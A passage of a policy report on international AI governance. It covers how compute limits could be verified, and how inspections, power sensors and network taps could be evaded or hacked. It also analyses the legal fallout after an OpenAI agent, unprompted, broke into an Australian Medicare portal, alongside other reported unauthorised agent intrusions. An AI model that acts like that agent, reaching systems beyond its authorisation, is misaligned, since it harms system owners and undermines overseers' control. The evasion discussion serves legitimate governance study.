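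Older chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers would do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, and 1% of those would fill a 10,000-chip data centre.

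A register of chips could miss those that are smuggled. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching countries barred from buying them, including China. It favours a system in which servers at known places send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. CSET thinks this system is affordable but has significant shortcomings, and would still send inspectors to follow up leads. A chip that is kept offline cannot reply, so a treaty would have to treat a missing reply as grounds for an inspection.

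A register reveals where data centres are and who owns them. Governments could probably accept this disclosure, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Satellite images and electricity records

Satellites can be used to look for large AI data centres without the host country's permission. The best clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

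The 10,000-chip limit is based on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But a cluster at that limit could break the MIRI draft's ban in three days, so satellites alone would not be enough to enforce the ban.

Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. With cooling, 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), and the United States has millions of commercial customers that use more. The method also needs the electricity company's help, and a site with its own generators would not show up in the records.

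### Inspections of data centres

Inspectors could start some work at once, such as counting chips, comparing serial numbers with the register, looking for hidden rooms and installing sealed cameras. If they could not establish what a site was doing, they could have its power cut and check that it stayed off. That is reliable, but it stops every use of the chips, so a government would resist it if the same chips also served hospitals or banks.

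Checking what running chips are doing is much harder. In one approach, the company saves records of its training, and the verifier repeats randomly chosen parts of the training on other computers. Matching results suggest that the company did what it declared. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might be able to fake results for work it never did, so the verifier would need further tests.

Repeating the work also requires the company's model, code and data, which are its most valuable secrets. The usual solution is a small computing centre that both sides secure. The verifier supplies and guards the machines so that it can trust the results. The host country controls what leaves the building, so that only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" gets out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* combines such a centre with special devices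 in ordinary data centres, and describes the scheme as possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

The same centre could run safety tests. A company might submit a weaker model than the one it uses, so the verifier would have to check that the tested model matches the one in the data centre. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) expects basic ways of doing this soon. Britain's AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential testing with Anthropic. The safety tests themselves are still immature and are the weaker part of the process.

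### Devices on or beside chips

Security features built into a chip could restrict it to approved system software and produce a signed record of each job, showing which code and data went into a model. In principle this gives the clearest view of what a chip has done while keeping the model secret. Nvidia and other chip designers already offer basic versions of these features.

The chip security technologies that could be used to check compliance are not ready for a treaty between rivals. Intel reported 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. A state that controls the building where the chips are kept can also take its time attacking them. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

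Separate devices are more promising in the short term, because both governments could help design them and add them to existing data centres. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips, and the verifier would compare these samples with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap that needs no processor that both sides trust, but gives only a schematic design. Taps are of little use if the operator encrypts the traffic and withholds the key.

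Other devices measure electrical current. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. Software that learned only from those recordings then caught nearly all the prohibited training, including training he had disguised in several ways. But he used only one chip and a very small model, and the method can fail without warning if the operator corrupts the original recordings.

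In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested whether methods for telling AI training from other computing work hold up against deliberate evasion. In November, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) still treated it as an open question how tightly power readings can bound the amount of hidden computing.

Any device placed in a rival's data centre could also be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the designs simple, publishing them openly, and taking apart randomly chosen units to look for hidden functions.

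### Reporting by staff

People are the simplest source of evidence, and probably one of the few that could expose a very small cluster. Many people work on frontier projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. A treaty could give staff regular private meetings with inspectors, protection from retaliation and rewards for reporting a breach. Inspectors could also interview employees, using only agreed questions to protect trade secrets.

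A government could respond by using a small, carefully watched team. Reporting a breach would take great courage in a country that treats it as treason. The method may also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people may know what a project involves.

Companies' own reports are useful for comparison with other evidence, but they do not replace outside oversight, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes.

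Baker and colleagues conclude that, for projects that use thousands of chips for months, states could eventually verify compliance with confidence by combining several methods. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute limit falls. Both judgements can be right, and together they favour a treaty with a fairly high limit, at least at first. That would leave more dangerous training legal, which the MIRI draft is meant to avoid.

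### What do other inspection systems suggest?

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) separates two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often mix up. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, mainly by detecting in time whether a significant amount of material has gone missing. Arms control treaties let rival states check each other's weapons.

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 sites, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. Its inspectors can weigh uranium and swab for particles left behind after it has been moved. A finished computation leaves no such residue on a chip, so an AI inspector would depend much more on records made while the computation was running.

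Nuclear inspectors have also faced the problem of undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same complex. States later agreed on broader inspection rights, but inspectors still often learn of violations from national intelligence services.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer match in one way, because ordinary factories handle chemicals that could be used in weapons. Its organisation in The Hague has about 100 inspectors. Host countries may cover unrelated equipment and papers during a visit. Any party can demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspected site in another party's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the organisation's council can stop it.

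The MIRI draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention but lets either member of its own council block an inspection. The convention's rule is clearly better, but no party has ever requested a challenge inspection under it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Both objections apply to small AI clusters, since a server room is as easy to disguise as a laboratory.

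Better technology may not settle arguments over how much inspection a treaty needs. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects a similar tension over AI, because access that gives one side more assurance also shows it more of the other's secrets.

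Past practice suggests that American and Chinese officials would inspect each other's sites before they trusted an international agency to do it. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that the parties did the checking themselves in 58 of 61 verification arrangements under two-country arms agreements. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. Panda considers politics to have been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and expects the same for AI.

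### Why is a promise not to hack so hard to check?

Agreements on state cyber operations have no comparable verification, because inspectors would have almost nothing to count. For these operations, an intelligence agency needs skilled people, ordinary computers and knowledge of software flaws. It can copy a hacking tool in seconds, and network defenders use many of the same tools. Unlike a missile, a hacking tool could also stop working after an inspection, because the maker of the targeted software might then fix the flaw that the tool exploits.

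States can therefore only watch for attacks and try to work out who was responsible. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The deal included no inspections. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen, but the fall had begun more than a year before the deal, and some hackers may have become harder to detect. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

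AI verification would have the same weakness because it would depend on computers. Hackers could attack the chip register, the cameras, the network taps or the shared testing centre. A government might do so to hide a banned training run, or to steal the model it was supposed to be checking. It could use a frontier model to find flaws in these systems.

A treaty could ban hacking the monitoring equipment, much as the US–Soviet arms agreements of 1972 banned interference with the satellites and other technical means that each side used to check the other's compliance. But such a ban would be hard to verify, like other promises about cyber operations. Monitoring devices should therefore be simple and stay off the internet wherever possible, and inspectors should keep counting chips by hand and interviewing staff, since a hacker cannot easily falsify the results.

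## Which forum applies when an AI agent breaks into a computer abroad?

No forum is clearly in charge when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer without anyone telling it to. An OpenAI agent did this to an Australian government website in June 2026. The Budapest Convention was the only treaty on computer crime in force between Australia and the United States, and its offences require intent. No international agreement obliged OpenAI or the American government to warn Australia. So far the case has led mainly to plans for new Australian law.

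### What happened?

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

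| Australian date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident |
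| 24 September (still the 23rd in New York) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Albanese dated the break-in to 18 July. He probably meant 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when the break-in happened.

The direct harm was small. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records, as Compton (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive". He was more worried that the agent had got past a barrier without being told to: "it was unintended. It wasn't asked to."

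There have been other cases. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth.

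### Which agreements connect the countries?

| Agreement | Australia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Party | Party | Has not joined |
| UN cybercrime convention (not in force) | Signed | Not signed | Signed |
| AI convention (not in force) | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Incident channel | Not included | Agreed to set it up | Agreed to set it up |
| UN Charter | Party | Party, with a veto in the Security Council | Party, with a veto in the Security Council |

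### Is it a crime if nobody meant it to happen?

Article 2 of the Budapest Convention covers intentional access to a computer system "without right". Nobody in Australia had given OpenAI permission to see the unpublished data, so the access was without right. Intent is much harder to establish. The drafters left the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law, so whether the access was intentional depends mostly on Australian law. If Australia wanted to extradite someone, American law would matter too.

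Australia wrote its computer offences in 2001 to match the Budapest Convention, and they focus on intent and outcome, according to AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime*. Under section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code, it is an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data if the person intends to cause the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff may well have "caused" the access, because the Code counts any conduct that substantially contributes to it. But a person intends a result only if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, so knowing that an agent might misbehave is not enough.

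Some countries define intent more broadly. German law, for example, can treat people as acting intentionally if they foresee a result as possible and accept it. A developer there who had watched an agent break out of several tests, and then ran it again with the same safeguards, would be at greater risk of conviction.

The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* raises the possibility of criminal recklessness in the July case, because OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour. The paper is good evidence that the risk was foreseeable, and every disclosed incident makes the next one easier to foresee. But the paper does not show that anyone knew a particular agent would enter a particular system, which is closer to what the Australian offence requires.

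Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should look for fault in the agent itself. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions. They would judge the programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue instead that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons, and that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law.

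Ayres and Balkin's approach is easier to fit into the cybercrime treaties, since a court cannot usefully imprison or fine software. But O'Keefe and colleagues offer regulators a helpful test, which is whether the agent's actions would have been a crime if a human had done the same. A human researcher who did what the agent did, knowing that the data was off limits, would probably have committed a crime. That is a good reason to call the agent unsafe, even if no employee is guilty of a crime.

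### Can OpenAI be liable as a company?

The Budapest Convention's rule on companies does not fit this case well, because it requires a human being to commit the offence. Under Article 12, a party must be able to hold a company liable if one of its leaders commits an offence for its benefit, or if a leader's poor supervision allows a person under the company's authority to commit one. Poor supervision of software is therefore not enough. Article 18 of the UN cybercrime convention is looser and refers to a company's "participation in the offences", but it still requires an offence.

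Australian law goes further than either treaty requires. A court can find that a company had criminal intent if its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, so prosecutors do not always need to identify a guilty manager. They would still have to prove that OpenAI's culture led to illegal access, and evidence of careless testing may not be enough.

A prosecution looks unlikely. In September Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Schock's *Australien prüft Strafrecht für unsichere KI-Modelle* (2026) cites a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to which the federal police had received no formal complaint and were not investigating. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a November report in The Guardian that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident.

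The government is instead considering a new offence that would avoid the problem of intent. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to explore a "failure to prevent" offence. This would apply to a company whose AI model engages in harmful conduct if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent the bribery of foreign officials. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* calls the AI version a world first. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

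Reasonable steps would be hard to define. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet expects advanced AI to keep behaving in ways that are "difficult to predict, monitor and control". The offence could also be hard to enforce abroad. If the United States had no matching crime, the dual criminality rule would let it refuse to extradite an executive or search an office for evidence.

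A company can also face civil or administrative liability. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, raises the possibility of suing an AI provider for a serious invasion of privacy. That claim would be weak here, because the agent apparently saw no personal information. Fines from a regulator are more realistic for future cases. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to create such a regulator.

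If Australia opened an investigation, the Budapest Convention would help it gather evidence. Australia could ask its American contact point to have OpenAI's logs preserved. Under Article 32, OpenAI could also consent to hand over its own data without involving the US government, and it has already offered Australia supporting evidence. However, Australian officials had to rely heavily on the company's account. They were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, two days before Albanese spoke publicly.

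### Is the United States responsible?

The United States is almost certainly not responsible for the break-in itself. OpenAI is a private company, and there is no public evidence that the US government instructed, directed or controlled its tests. The United States is not responsible merely because the company is American or because the agent may have run on American servers. It could be responsible if a US agency had ordered the test.

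Due diligence is a more serious possibility, since it concerns what a state lets others do from its territory. Even if the duty is binding in cyberspace, which governments disagree about, it applies only to harm that a state knows about. OpenAI did not record the break-in until August, and nothing public suggests that American officials knew about it in June. Many lawyers also think the duty covers only serious harm, and viewing unpublished spending totals is very unlikely to qualify.

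The United States would have a weaker defence next time, because it now knows that American companies' agents have broken into outside systems during tests. Australia could argue that this knowledge requires reasonable precautions, such as rules to keep risky tests off the open internet. The United States could reply that the duty concerns particular operations, not a general danger. Corfu Channel gives some support to that reply. The court inferred Albania's knowledge from the circumstances, but only its knowledge of one specific minefield.

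The 11 voluntary norms add little. Norm (c) concerns internationally wrongful acts, and a private company's accident normally isn't one. Norm (h) covers attacks on critical infrastructure, which probably doesn't include a statistics portal. The closest match is norm (j), on responsible reporting of security flaws, because OpenAI told Australia about the flaw its agent found. But that norm is for states, and it doesn't address a company that finds a flaw by breaking in.

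### Would the AI convention have required precautions?

If the AI convention had been in force and both countries had been parties, the duty to take precautions would have fallen on the United States, because OpenAI develops its models there. OpenAI would have had duties only through American law or policy. Australia would have had to manage the risks of AI used by its own agencies and companies, but the convention would not have required it to protect the portal from other people's AI agents.

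The United States could have pointed to the exclusion for research on systems "not yet made available for use", since this was an internal agent that OpenAI had not released. Australia's best answer would have been that the exclusion does not apply to testing that could interfere with human rights. Just before it entered the portal, the agent had been trying to get non-public medical data elsewhere. A test that lets an agent without safeguards look for health data on the live internet could easily give it access to someone's private records, even though this one apparently did not.

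That argument seems persuasive. If it succeeded, the United States would have needed measures to identify and reduce the risk, perhaps including isolated test environments and closer monitoring. But if the United States had chosen "other appropriate measures" for private companies, it could have relied on voluntary commitments from OpenAI.

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Fortune, 2026) that the case exposes a "huge blind spot in AI policy". The convention's research exclusion is a good example, since both that break-in and the Australian one happened during internal work.

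### Who should have told Australia?

No treaty or norm required anyone to tell Australia about the break-in. Article 26 of the Budapest Convention allows, but does not require, a government to volunteer information that might help another party's investigation. The treaty's 24-hour contact points serve investigators, and the UN's directory of cyber contacts serves governments. The US government could have used either, but only after it learned of the break-in. Australia and the United States both belong to the network of government AI testing institutes, but that network compares test methods and does not handle emergencies.

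OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, such as flaws found by outside researchers. The agency first handled the message much like any other tip. Staff took about a day and a half to see the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

PM&C finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, whose procedures were designed for malicious hacking and not for a novel incident like this one. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before disclosing the incident. He now thinks it is better to give partial information early. OpenAI had already apologised in late September and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare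 hack, creates task force* (2026).

Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. This is the strongest argument for mandatory reporting, because a victim cannot ask for help with an intrusion it has not noticed. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a reporting duty.

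The review also suggests legal protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. These protections could conflict with a new criminal offence, since a company that fears prosecution has a reason to delay reporting for a few weeks while its lawyers investigate. One solution would be to treat prompt reporting as part of the "reasonable steps" a company must take, and to punish concealment more heavily than the accident.

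### Could the Security Council act?

The Security Council could discuss the case but would do little about it. Australia is not on the Council, but Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any UN member state bring the Council a dispute or situation that might endanger international peace. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Albanese described the break-in in a speech at the UN. He made it public on the same day that OpenAI's Sam Altman addressed the Council's meeting on frontier AI.

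The Security Council could issue a binding order only if it decided that the intrusion was a threat to peace, which is not plausible for a brief intrusion into health statistics. It might well decide that if an agent shut down hospitals in several countries. The United States could still veto any order directed at it or its companies.

Australia could not easily take the United States to court either. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Under the Budapest Convention, a dispute goes to that court only if both sides agree.

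### What if the developer were Chinese and the victim American?

Suppose a Chinese company's agent had entered a US federal health website in the same way. Intent would pose much the same problem, because the main American hacking statute punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". But no cybercrime treaty in force binds both countries. The United States could formally ask China for evidence under a mutual legal assistance agreement they signed in 2000. The two countries have no extradition treaty, and an indictment would have little effect unless the suspect travelled abroad.

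The company would also find it harder to clear itself. OpenAI could send Australia evidence on its own initiative, but under China's Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to foreign police or courts. American investigators would probably suspect Chinese intelligence, and a delay in producing the logs would make them more suspicious. If they found that the company had acted on the government's instructions, China would be responsible under international law.

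If the incident channel works as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described, the Chinese government would use it to warn Washington about an intrusion by a Chinese model. But neither government has said that the channel is open, and an intrusion that exposed only spending totals might not count as serious. Beijing also might not know about the intrusion. OpenAI took nearly two months to find what its agent had done, and a Chinese company with weaker monitoring could take longer.

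The United States would have no claim against China under the AI convention, which China has not signed. It could call a Security Council meeting, but China could veto any order.

Washington could do much more alone than Australia could, such as imposing sanctions or further restricting the company's access to American chips. Australia needs American AI companies' cooperation, and its review recommends encouraging them to set up research and safety work in the country to give the government more leverage over them.

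## How do the forums overlap, and where do they conflict or leave gaps?

The forums overlap most on cybercrime, where two treaties have nearly the same scope. The widest gaps are in military AI and in frontier models not yet released. Direct legal conflict is rare because most of the AI texts are not binding and the treaties let their parties keep using other agreements. Governments more often disagree about which forum should handle a subject, because each forum has different members and voting rules.

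Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African states were among the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement is a treaty, so the organisation will have a firmer legal footing than the AI summits, but its members may still have no duties on frontier safety.

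| Treaty or forum | Legal force | Membership | Subject | Main duty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Binding | 82 parties | Cybercrime, electronic evidence | Outlaw listed acts; help other parties investigate | Reviews by the committee of parties |
| UN cybercrime convention | Not yet in force | 96 signatories, 3 ratifications | Cybercrime, electronic evidence | Much the same | Future conference of parties; a court clause that states can reject |
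| Global Mechanism | Voluntary norms | All UN members | States' cyber operations | Follow the 11 norms | None |
| AI convention | Not yet in force | 21 signatories, 1 ratification | Civil AI and human rights | Manage risks to rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight bodies; reports to a conference |
| Scientific Panel | None | 40 experts | Evidence on civil AI | None for states | None |
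| Global Dialogue | None | All UN members | Civil AI | None | None |
| UN Security Council | Can bind all UN members | 15 states | Threats to peace | Obey its decisions, none of which limits AI so far | Sanctions or force, subject to veto |
| AI summits | Political | Varies | Mostly civil AI | Keep voluntary pledges | Publicity |
| Network of testing institutes | Political | Nine countries and the EU | Tests of AI models | Compare methods | None |
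| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Voluntary code | G7 and EU, with over 50 supporters | Developers of advanced AI | Encourage use of the code | Published company reports |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding treaty | 38 founding members | Access to AI, cooperation | Cooperate on AI | None announced |
| US–China incident channel | Political | Two countries | Serious AI incidents | Warn the other government | None |
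| Conventional weapons convention | Binding, but no protocol on autonomous weapons | 128 parties | Weapons | Write an "instrument" on autonomous weapons | None for these weapons |
| Military AI summits | Political | 35 countries endorsed the 2026 text | Military AI | Follow agreed principles | None |

The next table shows where six major powers stand. Of the six, only the United States, Brazil and nearly all EU members have a cybercrime treaty from this list in force. India signed the UN convention on 25 September, according to Overheid.nl, but has not ratified it.

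| Treaty or forum | United States | China | Russia | EU | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Party | Outside | Outside | 26 of 27 members are parties | Outside | Party |
| UN cybercrime convention | Not signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Global Mechanism | Opposes a new treaty | Insists on consensus | Wants a treaty | Opposes a new treaty | Takes part | Wants more work on international law |
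| AI convention | Signed | Outside | Outside | Ratified | Outside | Outside |
| Global Dialogue | Takes part, but rejects global governance | Wants a larger UN role | Wants governments to decide by consensus | Supports it | Takes part | Takes part |
| Security Council | Veto | Veto | Veto | No seat, but France has a veto | No current seat | No current seat |
| Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Outside | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
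| Network of testing institutes | Member | Outside | Outside | Member | Outside | Outside |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Member | Outside | Outside | Takes part | Outside the G7 | Outside the G7 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Signed and approved | Signed | Outside | No signature reported | Signed |
| Incident channel | Agreed to it | Agreed to it | Not included | Not included | Not included | Not included |
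| Autonomous weapons talks | Prefers voluntary norms | Has not committed to a treaty | Rejects negotiations | Members divided | Wanted more time | Wants a protocol |

### Which treaty applies when two cover the same case?

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives default rules for successive treaties on the same subject:

- If a treaty expressly gives way to another, the other one prevails.
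- Between states that have joined both treaties, the earlier one applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one.
- Between a state that has joined both and a state that has joined only one, the treaty they share applies.

Obligations under the UN Charter override all of these. The United States and India have not joined the Vienna Convention, but American officials treat much of it as customary law.

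Suppose the UN cybercrime convention is in force and Brazil, France and Russia have ratified it. Brazil and the United States would still use the Budapest Convention, the only one both have joined. Brazil and Russia would use the UN convention. Brazil and France would be parties to both. By default, the later treaty would prevail where they conflict, but Article 60 of the UN convention lets parties apply other agreements on the same matters, whether older or newer. Brazilian police who wanted French phone records in a theft case with a three-year maximum sentence could therefore use the Budapest Convention, which lacks the UN convention's four-year threshold. Article 39 of the Budapest Convention has a similar clause, but it requires any different arrangement to be consistent with that convention's objectives and principles.

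A state can usually comply with both treaties by meeting the stricter duty, so most differences between them are not conflicts. Treaties conflict only if one requires what another forbids. For example, another government might ask France under the UN convention for a dissident's emails, when handing them over would breach the European Convention on Human Rights. France could refuse without breaching either treaty, because Article 60 of the UN convention preserves a party's other obligations under international law and the convention has its own grounds for refusal.

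Officials also have to check what each state has declared. Azerbaijan will accept the UN convention as a legal basis for extradition with any other party, while Viet Nam will accept it only with parties that also do, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. The two countries could therefore use the convention for extradition between them, but Viet Nam could not use it with a party that extradites only under separate treaties.

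Article 27 of the AI convention lets parties apply existing agreements on the same matters if they respect the convention's object and purpose. EU members must apply EU rules among themselves, so the AI Act would govern dealings between France and Germany. The convention would govern the EU's dealings with Japan if Japan ratified it. Under Article 21, the convention does not reduce human rights that other treaties or national laws guarantee.

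A future AI safety treaty could conflict with trade law. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose would ban some imports from uncertified countries, but World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict such bans, with exceptions that include national security. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) reports that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Negotiators of an AI treaty would need to resolve this conflict early if they wanted to restrict market access as a penalty.

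The rules on successive treaties do not apply to voluntary texts. If a government endorsed a G7 code and a UN declaration that recommended opposite things, no legal rule would determine which took priority.

### What connects the forums in practice?

Some forums share a secretariat. The Council of Europe runs both the Budapest Convention and the AI convention. The UN's disarmament office supports the Global Mechanism and the autonomous weapons talks. UNODC serves the committee that drafted the UN cybercrime convention and will serve its conference of parties. It also trains national authorities to investigate and prosecute cybercrime.

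The UN holds cybercrime talks mostly in Vienna, talks on state hacking in New York and weapons talks in Geneva, which puts a strain on countries with few diplomats. The African Group supported having just three thematic groups in the Global Mechanism partly to save resources, according to interface.

Individuals also link the forums. Egriselda López of El Salvador chairs the Global Mechanism until the end of 2027 and co-chaired the first Global Dialogue. Her role in the Dialogue ended with the summary of 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. She can still pass on what she learned there, but this direct link will be lost unless her successors replace it. Yoshua Bengio provides a similar link between the Bletchley summit's scientific report and the UN's Scientific Panel.

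Forums also borrow one another's work. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* calls the instruments that others build on "anchors" and the connections to them "hooks". For example, it connects the questionnaire under the G7's Hiroshima process to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. A company could in principle reuse some of its questionnaire answers for those duties. Such links need no new treaty, but they mostly help companies that already want to comply.

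Voting blocs repeat their disputes in different forums. Russia has fought over the role of outside observers in the cybercrime committee, the Global Mechanism and the weapons talks. But the blocs change with the subject. The United States usually sides with the EU on state hacking, yet it voted with Russia against negotiations on autonomous weapons, and both countries resist international control of AI. Brazil belongs to the Budapest Convention and wants a protocol on autonomous weapons. It also sent a minister to the signing in Shanghai, as a photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows.

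Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure the division over AI. They scored 15 instruments and institutions on the emphasis each gives to several principles, then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act scored −2, the AI convention −1.5, the UN's Dialogue and Panel 0, and China's organisation +2. Only China's organisation and an earlier Chinese declaration had both a high score and membership open to every state. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance, centred on sovereignty and development.

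Part of that conclusion is built into the formula, which subtracts safety from development as if they were opposites. A forum that emphasises both could therefore score the same as one that emphasises neither. The researchers also relied on their own judgement and had not tested whether others would give the same scores.

They expected the members to be mainly developing countries, and the July signatures fit that so far. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group now attached to the OECD. But Brazil and Serbia belong to that group and also signed, so the two poles are less separate than the scores suggest.

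### Why do states move issues between forums?

Forum shopping means taking an issue to the body where a government expects the best result. Cihon and colleagues describe four ways of doing it: moving an issue to another body, leaving a body, creating a new one, or working in several at once so that they compete.

Patents and copyright provide a historical example of countries moving negotiations from one forum to another. Developing countries wanted to deal with these subjects in the UN Conference on Trade and Development. Despite their protests, richer countries pushed the subjects to the World Intellectual Property Organization and later to the WTO. An early AI example began in 2018, when Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked the proposal at the G7 in 2019, so the panel's supporters took the negotiations to the OECD.

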